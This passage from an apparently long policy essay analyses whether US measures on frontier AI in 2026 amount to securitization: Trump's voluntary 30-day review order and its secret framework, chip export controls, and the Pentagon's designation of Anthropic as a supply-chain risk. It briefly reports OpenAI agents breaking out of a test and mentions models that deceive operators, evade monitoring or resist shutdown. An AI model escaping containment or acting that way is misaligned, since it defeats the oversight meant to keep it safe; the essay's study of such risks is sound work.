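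Companies get fairly little in return. The government has to protect their secrets, officials share test results "as appropriate", and the companies have a say in who the partners are. The companies receive no money, no protection from lawsuits and no certificate that a model is safe. A company could not sue under the order if officials mishandled its model, because a standard clause at the end rules out any enforceable rights.

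Section 3 also has no procedure for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Officials cannot use it to delay a release or demand changes, and its last paragraph rules out reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government had gained no authority to approve or block launches. The paragraph limits only what section 3 can authorise, so it would not stop Congress, or a president relying on another law, from creating a licence later.

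### Mythos and the postponed signing

The immediate cause of the order was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model's release for this reason. This caused alarm across Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic gave the model to a few partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The trusted-partner arrangement in Trump's order looks very much like an official version of these programmes.

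Trump meant to sign the order in May. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), he cancelled the signing ceremony after technology executives had already gathered at the White House. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from several prominent executives. CBS News quoted Trump as saying he cancelled because parts of the order might interfere with America's lead over China.

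Accounts differ on how much the order changed between draft and signing. SiliconANGLE calls the signed order narrower, and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that the review period fell from 90 days to 30, though the draft was already voluntary. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. These accounts are compatible if the length of the review was the main change. That change was large for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. It also suggests that Trump did not think the country's survival was at stake, since a president who did would probably not have cut the review by two-thirds to protect a commercial lead.

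Trump justified the order on grounds of national security, writing that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but introduces "new national security considerations" that agencies must address together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity. The order does not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. The word "safety" does not appear, and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk".

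### The unpublished framework

Officials began to influence releases before they had finished writing the rules. In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations got early access to the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves (reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases. Officials had also told the government's testing centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

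The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Two days later an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but would not describe it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details, and that the order did not require publication.

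According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights, and must combine state-of-the-art ability with national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, fewer employees can use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, not early versions.

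The framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. A company can restrict a closed model after release if somebody discovers a new danger, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Part of the reason for the exclusion is that some of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, who would have no reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," a lobbyist told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But the framework also leaves out American developers of open models, who could have taken part.

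Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the use of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the administration created the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by then both left and right were demanding publication. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the text was still unpublished. The government released 132 pages of records that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little.

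Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

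Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of the 30 withheld records that came with the refusal. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. The government identified only one record for the legal authority, a draft of the executive order from 24 May.

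The government cited national security as one ground for withholding the framework. But Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking. No court seems to have ruled on the refusal by early November.

### Is the review voluntary in practice?

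No law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is too strong if licensing means a legal requirement. It is more careful to say that a company would be unwise to refuse. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. A source told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces".

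There is some evidence for this. The index shows that the government clears individual partners, which goes further than the joint selection described in the order, although it worked from customer lists that the companies supplied. OpenAI and Anthropic also withheld new models from Britain's AI Security Institute in September when the White House asked them to, again without a legal order. Companies faced almost no consequences for missing the voluntary promises they made in 2023, but the government now has influence over whether they can give a new model to their most important customers, which they badly want to do.

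The clearest proof of compulsion would be a company losing contracts or facing an investigation after it declined the review. No such case seems to be publicly known. Such a case might raise a constitutional problem as well as a political one. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of enforcement to make private companies suppress speech on the government's behalf. The ruling would apply only if a court treated releasing a model as speech, and that question is unsettled.

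Companies outside the process have a different complaint, which is that they cannot see the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories said this put them at a disadvantage. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had pointed out that such companies would have to decide whether to opt in to a framework they had not read. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the partners or the reasons for any result. A published licensing rule would at least let a rejected company see which condition it had failed to meet.

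### Proposals for outside assessors and published criteria

In October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed two changes that would leave the review voluntary and the tests classified.

Liu's first concern is that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the small group of agencies can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and limits on their outside work mean they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still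 make the final decision, as they do when the government authorises cloud services for federal use. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

The other proposal concerns trusted partners, for which there are no public criteria. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish qualifications based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A water company or a hospital network could then see whether it was eligible. Published qualifications would also make favouritism easier to detect, which matters because The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America.

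The second proposal is stronger. Publishing the qualifications would not help an attacker pass or evade a hacking test, so there is little reason to keep them secret. The first proposal would protect the review from AI companies' influence better than from errors shared across the security agencies. The Defense Department pays for much of these centres' work, and the NSA sponsors one of the four that Liu names. The centres might well catch a badly designed test, but they are less independent of the agencies than a court or a university laboratory would be.

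### Secrecy and the security agencies

On its face, the order does not meet the rule-breaking test. Officials may ask companies for help without a statute, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts national security and confidential business information from disclosure, subject to review by a judge. The order would meet the test if officials had forced companies to take part, because an agency needs authority from Congress to do that. Protect Democracy's complaint about missing legal authority therefore amounts to a claim that the review is not voluntary.

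The secrecy matters more than this result suggests. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed secrecy among the things an actor can gain by invoking a threat to survival, and no other measure on frontier AI has rules that the public may not read. A binding rule would normally have to appear in the Federal Register after a period of public comment, as Biden's proposed reporting rule did. The administration avoided both steps by keeping the framework voluntary. Voluntariness therefore helped to make the secrecy possible, and treating it simply as evidence of normal politics that offsets the secrecy is a mistake.

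On the other hand, this amount of secrecy is common in American policy on hacking. For years the government kept secret its procedure for deciding whether to tell manufacturers about software flaws its agencies had found. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a redacted copy only by suing, and the White House published the procedure in 2017. Classifying hacking tests is easy to defend, because a detailed list of what a model can break into would help criminals. The same secrecy is much harder to justify for seven pages on confidentiality, access and timing.

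On the legal test, the order comes closer to the exception than the European and American laws do. It relies on no new law or emergency power. Trump cited only his general authority as president, whereas Biden had used a defence statute and a declared emergency. But Floyd's third category covers a state that turns its existing security apparatus on a new issue, and here an intelligence agency judges commercial products before their release. The issue is only partly new, because the NSA has protected government networks for decades and already oversees the evaluation of commercial security products for sensitive government systems against its published requirements. Influencing which private customers receive a product first is a bigger departure.

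The acceptance test gives a weaker result. Trump did not ask Congress to approve anything, and the technology industry, the most influential audience, apparently used its influence to get a shorter review. Several lawmakers wanted more ordinary arrangements. Lori Trahan, for instance, called for a civilian agency to do the reviews, according to Nolan.

The order easily passes the action-and-justification test, because agencies and companies changed what they did and the president named a threat to US security.

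### A late effect of the 2023 warnings?

Nearly everything about the order fits a response to hacking. The tests measure cyber capabilities, the partners' role is to repair systems, and Trump acted within weeks of the Mythos announcement after more than a year of removing rules on AI. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* adds that the leaked contents do not seem to address the central concerns of AI safety. The review's timing also fits, because it covers nearly finished models in their last month before release, when a government could still patch its networks before criminals get a new tool. That would be too late to prevent a loss of control during development. An AI system might escape while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test in July.

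Yet the 2023 warnings probably influenced the order indirectly. In July 2023, companies had already promised the White House that they would test models for hacking ability before release. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that the government was already running under agreements its safety institute signed in 2024. Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, also held Mythos back and explained why. A less cautious company might have released it, and officials would then have faced a crisis with no time for a review. Most likely, Trump acted because of hacking, and he could use people and methods that the earlier concern about catastrophe had produced.

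Several kinds of evidence could overturn that account. The classified benchmark might include tests of whether a model copies itself, deceives its operators or evades monitoring. Some of these behaviors overlap with hacking, so including the tests would prove little unless officials had said they were worried about losing control. Earlier drafts of the order and internal memos could show whether anyone drew on the 2023 statements, or whether work on the order began before Mythos. How officials treat particular models would be better evidence. If the 2023 fear were driving the policy, the government would want to look first at a new model that was mediocre at hacking but repeatedly resisted being shut down in tests. Under the order as written, the NSA's director would have no reason to classify it as a covered model.

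## Chip export controls and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

AI companies can legally refuse the review that Trump set up in June 2026, but American officials used compulsion in two other cases. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. In early 2026 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tried to cut Anthropic off from military work and from every company that does business with the military, because Anthropic would not lift two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. In both cases officials said they were protecting the United States.

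### How a chip licence works

An American company that wants to export a product checks how the government classifies it, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If these factors mean the export needs a licence, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also ran Biden's reporting duty. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy can review the application. Under a "presumption of denial" they will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the result open. Anyone who knowingly exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese company manufactures.

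The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing speed but slower connections. A year later the bureau removed the connection limit and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the A100 and the A800 this gives:

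312 × 16 = 4,992

The threshold is 4,800, so the A800 now needed a licence too. The H100 scores about 15,800.

### Chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The bureau issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, arguing that advanced chips help China develop weapons, plan military operations and monitor its population. The rule also barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

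Besides closing the A800 gap, the October 2023 revision restricted sales based on where the buyer was headquartered. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that companies now needed a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a firm if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

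In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the bureau extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Close allies would have been largely exempt, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could buy. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule's stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted safety and security conditions. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's reporting duty used. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration began to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden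 Exits* (2025).

Trump then loosened some controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The licence conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026) limit total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. The recipient must also check its own customers to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

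Chinese developers could get around the export controls by renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Biden's proposal on foreign cloud customers, which never took effect, would mainly have required providers to identify and report them.

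### Why the public comments afterwards

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an American agency to publish a draft of a binding rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. It also lets people challenge the result in court. The Act makes an exception for military and foreign affairs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes further, exempting export controls issued under it from both the rulemaking procedure and ordinary judicial review under the 1946 Act. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution.

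The bureau therefore usually issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comment period ends. Most of the October 2022 rule was in force within two weeks, while the comment period ran until December. The bureau moved even faster on 29 September 2025, when it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, effective immediately (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”*, 2025).

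The bureau sometimes imposes export controls without publishing a rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. But when the bureau wanted to send AI companies a quarterly questionnaire, it asked for public comments first and never finished the rule.

### An exception that became permanent

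The general export statute lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept export controls in force by declaring an emergency under the same law that Biden later used for cloud companies. Congress ended this in 2018 with a permanent statute. Officials now handle tens of thousands of licence applications a year, most of them unrelated to AI.

The chip rules fail the rule-breaking test because Congress had already removed the rules that would have slowed the bureau. They meet the third part of Floyd's legal test only weakly. The bureau is an existing security body, but powerful computers were not new to it, since the United States already restricted their export by processing speed in the 1990s. The controls do better on the acceptance test than any measure based on danger to humanity. Congress gave the bureau its powers, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports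 of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The controls also pass the action-and-justification test, with China's military strength as the declared threat.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, describes export controls as governments imposing strategic priorities on commerce. That is accurate for the first rules, but commercial interests have since influenced the controls too. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that, under a deal between Trump and Xi, the United States suspended its September 2025 rule on subsidiaries for a year and China suspended new export controls on rare earths. The administration was evidently willing to trade at least some of these controls for concessions, which governments do not normally do with protection against a mortal threat.

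### Two limits on the use of Claude

The dispute with Anthropic looks much more like an emergency. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Defense Department had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

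That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide, within the law, how the country fights, and that a supplier should have no veto.

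On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. The company refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for those that needed a transition, and wrote that Anthropic was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk". About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

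### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said the department might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not dispute it.

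Hegseth would presumably have relied on the Act's power to impose priority contracts, which is far stronger than the power Biden used to send surveys. It is uncertain whether this would have worked, because Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The government could have replied that Anthropic negotiated special terms for military customers, so they were not regularly established.

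Judge Lin thought the threat to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude undermined the government's case, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two are less contradictory than that, since a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry that its supplier might withhold it. But the threat does suggest that the department mainly wanted Claude without conditions, because an agency that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force a suspected saboteur to remain its supplier.

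The department never carried out the threat. If it had, this would have been the clearest example of emergency legislation being used against an AI developer, and the stated purpose would have been to remove the company's safety limits.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes. Both let him exclude a supplier when necessary to protect national security, if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the statutes have different review procedures, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

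| | Section 3252, from the 2011 defence act | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Who reviews it | Ordinary federal courts | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
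| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo, written one working day after the public announcement. In it, the department warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this claim in court, because Anthropic had shown that it could not reach a model once the military was running it, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the department tests each version before using it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo had also told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Lin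 concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) saw the dispute differently, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies this as the operation to capture Venezuela's president. It quotes the majority as saying that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does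 it", so Anthropic's good intentions did not protect it from the designation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. Kevin Frazier draws on the law's history to reach a similar view in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026). He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, while Congress's own words point to narrower threats. The industry association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects that the ruling leaves all contractors less certain of their position (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

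The government's best argument is practical. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which both sides agree it was free to do, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from other contractors' military work. The D.C. Circuit did accept, however, that checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain.

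On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would grant it. Morse's reason was that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

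### Did Hegseth break a rule?

Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic comes closer to passing the rule-breaking test than anything else American officials have done about AI. A defence secretary needs authority from Congress to order private companies to boycott another company. Hegseth gave this order in the name of national security, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed it. But its lawyers argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, and never claimed that the danger entitled him to go beyond the law.

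Courts differ on whether the designation broke a rule. In Judge Lin's view, officials overrode the company's constitutional rights to free speech and a fair hearing, while the D.C. Circuit's view was that Congress had given Hegseth a very wide power and he used it. Under the rule-breaking test, the same measure can therefore count as exceptional or routine depending on how broadly judges read a statute. This is a weakness of the test, because it is least informative about the governments with the widest powers.

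The legal test gives a more reliable answer. Congress wrote section 3252 out of concern about attacks through global supply chains, and the department's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Using that power against an American company over contract terms fits Floyd's third category better than the chip rules or the 2026 review do. The designation also easily passes the action-and-justification test, since agencies began dropping Claude within hours and Trump and Hegseth both named a threat to the nation. But Lin found that the stated threat was a pretext, and the designation would count as successful securitization under this test even if she is right.

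Important audiences did not accept the claim. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and employees of rival AI companies supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while the opinion lists only one outside brief for the government. The courts' consent mattered most, and they gave it only in part. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

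Courts did restrain the government over the Anthropic designation, but they could do little about the chip rules, because Congress has exempted those rules from most judicial review. Even foreign companies can sometimes get a hearing under other security laws. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that officials should have given the Chinese company Hesai notice before labelling it a Chinese military company, although the court left the label in place.

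### Controls older than the warnings

The 2023 warnings cannot have produced the first chip export rule, which came out almost two months before ChatGPT and more than five months before the pause letter. This is a valid objection to using chip controls as a comparison. The timing also means that governments did not hear two warnings about AI at the same time and act on only one. Officials who worried about China in 2022 already had an export bureau, a statute and decades of practice, while people who worried about extinction in 2023 had to start by asking for institutions to be created.

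The comparison still shows how the government justifies compulsion, regardless of which came first. The warnings might also have influenced the later rules. The January 2025 rule is the most likely example, since it used the 10^26 threshold and attached safety conditions to chip sales. But its declared aim was to keep AI from malicious actors, which is a different problem from a model escaping its developer's control. The next administration also abandoned the rule before most of it became binding.

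### Does the nation have to be in danger?

Governments that cite a threat to national security do not always compel companies to act. Biden cited national security for a reporting duty that amounted to a questionnaire, and Trump cited it for a review that companies may decline. Compulsion also does not always depend on such a threat, since the European Commission can take a dangerous model off the market under a law based on trade within the EU.

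The American cases support only the narrower conclusion that a threat to the nation lets the executive use strong powers that Congress has already granted. The supply-chain statutes required Hegseth to take certain steps, such as notifying Congress under one and letting the supplier respond under the other, but he did not need a new law to exclude Anthropic. The Commerce Department can restrict a chip by letter. No comparable statute lets an official act because humanity is in danger. An official who feared extinction would therefore have good reason to describe the danger as a threat to national security, as the Commerce Department did when it justified the reporting duty. The reasons officials give are thus a better guide to what the law lets them do than to what they believe.

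Two cases from one country cannot show that compulsion in the name of humanity would fail, especially as both were chosen because they were coercive. They also differ from the 2023 warnings in that both involve someone who might act against the United States, whether the Chinese military or a supplier that officials called hostile. This difference may matter more than whether the nation or humanity is at risk. The supply-chain statutes require such a person, since one refers to an adversary and the other to "any person". A model that escaped its developer's control with nobody directing it would be hard to fit under either statute, however dangerous it was.

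## Stronger measures that were demanded and not adopted

Since 2023, scientists and company heads have asked for several stronger measures against the danger that AI might pose to humanity. Governments did not adopt them, but the refusals are still useful evidence of whether the acceptance test is met. That test requires only that the relevant audience agree that the danger would justify breaking a rule, and an audience's response to a direct request is one sign of whether it agrees.

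### The six-month pause

Any laboratory could have paused voluntarily in response to the March 2023 letter without breaking a rule. If laboratories did not pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. This would have overridden the ordinary principle that companies may do research unless a law forbids it. Most governments would have needed new legislation, because no regulator had authority over training runs.

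*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that "there was no pause." OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google announced in May, well within the six months the letter had requested, that it was training Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a competing company, xAI, in July. Governments did not act on the request for a moratorium either. Britain published a "pro-innovation" policy paper on AI one week after the letter.

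Italy's privacy regulator did block ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, but let it return four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and control over their data. The regulator relied on European data protection law and did not need to claim that anyone's survival was at stake.

Scientists have paused dangerous research before. In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. But the biologists asked a small and mostly publicly funded profession to put off a few types of experiment, while the AI letter asked competing companies to stop work on their main product.

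Amodei signed the extinction statement but still argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that the pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

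In his November essay, Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

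They disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take. If it takes a year or two, American companies could perhaps slow down for that long without losing their lead. Lifland expects it to take many years, which is longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough.

The demand for a pause has since become a demand for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports building it. No national legislature seems to have voted for a pause or a ban.

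### Licences for frontier developers

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. That September the senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included a body to license developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Microsoft also supported licensing.

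The framework never became law. In 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill requiring developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems, but Congress has not passed that either. By then Altman had changed his position. He told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A year later, Trump's order on model review expressly ruled out reading its voluntary scheme as a licence.

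Licensing would have required companies to get permission before releasing a model, as the makers of drugs and aircraft already must under ordinary law. Senators could therefore accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still reject licensing for ordinary reasons, such as the fear that it would protect large companies from small ones. But Congress's failure to adopt a strong measure within its normal powers makes it hard to argue that it had accepted the case for going beyond them.

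In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit is meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their own successors. It is the most unusual element, since drug regulators, for example, can keep an unsafe medicine off the market but do not limit how quickly the industry develops better ones.

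### An international agency with inspectors

Less than a week after Altman's testimony, he and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The new agency would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency.

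Governments did not create an international agency to inspect AI laboratories. The UN's advisory body on AI considered an agency in its final report in September 2024 and decided not to recommend one yet. A year later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This was close to a veto, because inspectors who could not enter American laboratories would miss many of the most capable models.

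The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. In November 2025 researchers published a complete draft of a more ambitious agreement, which would prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. They conceded that the agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets, and no state has adopted it.

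Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious harm. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law. If they are right, strict regulation would enforce existing rules rather than break them, and governments that did nothing would be violating them.

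The argument works better as a proposal than as a description of current law. The article acknowledges that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and even a state with a duty to regulate might not have to accept foreign inspectors. The United States has taken a much smaller step. Amodei credits the White House with moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would let each government decide what to tell the other.

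### Permission to slow down together

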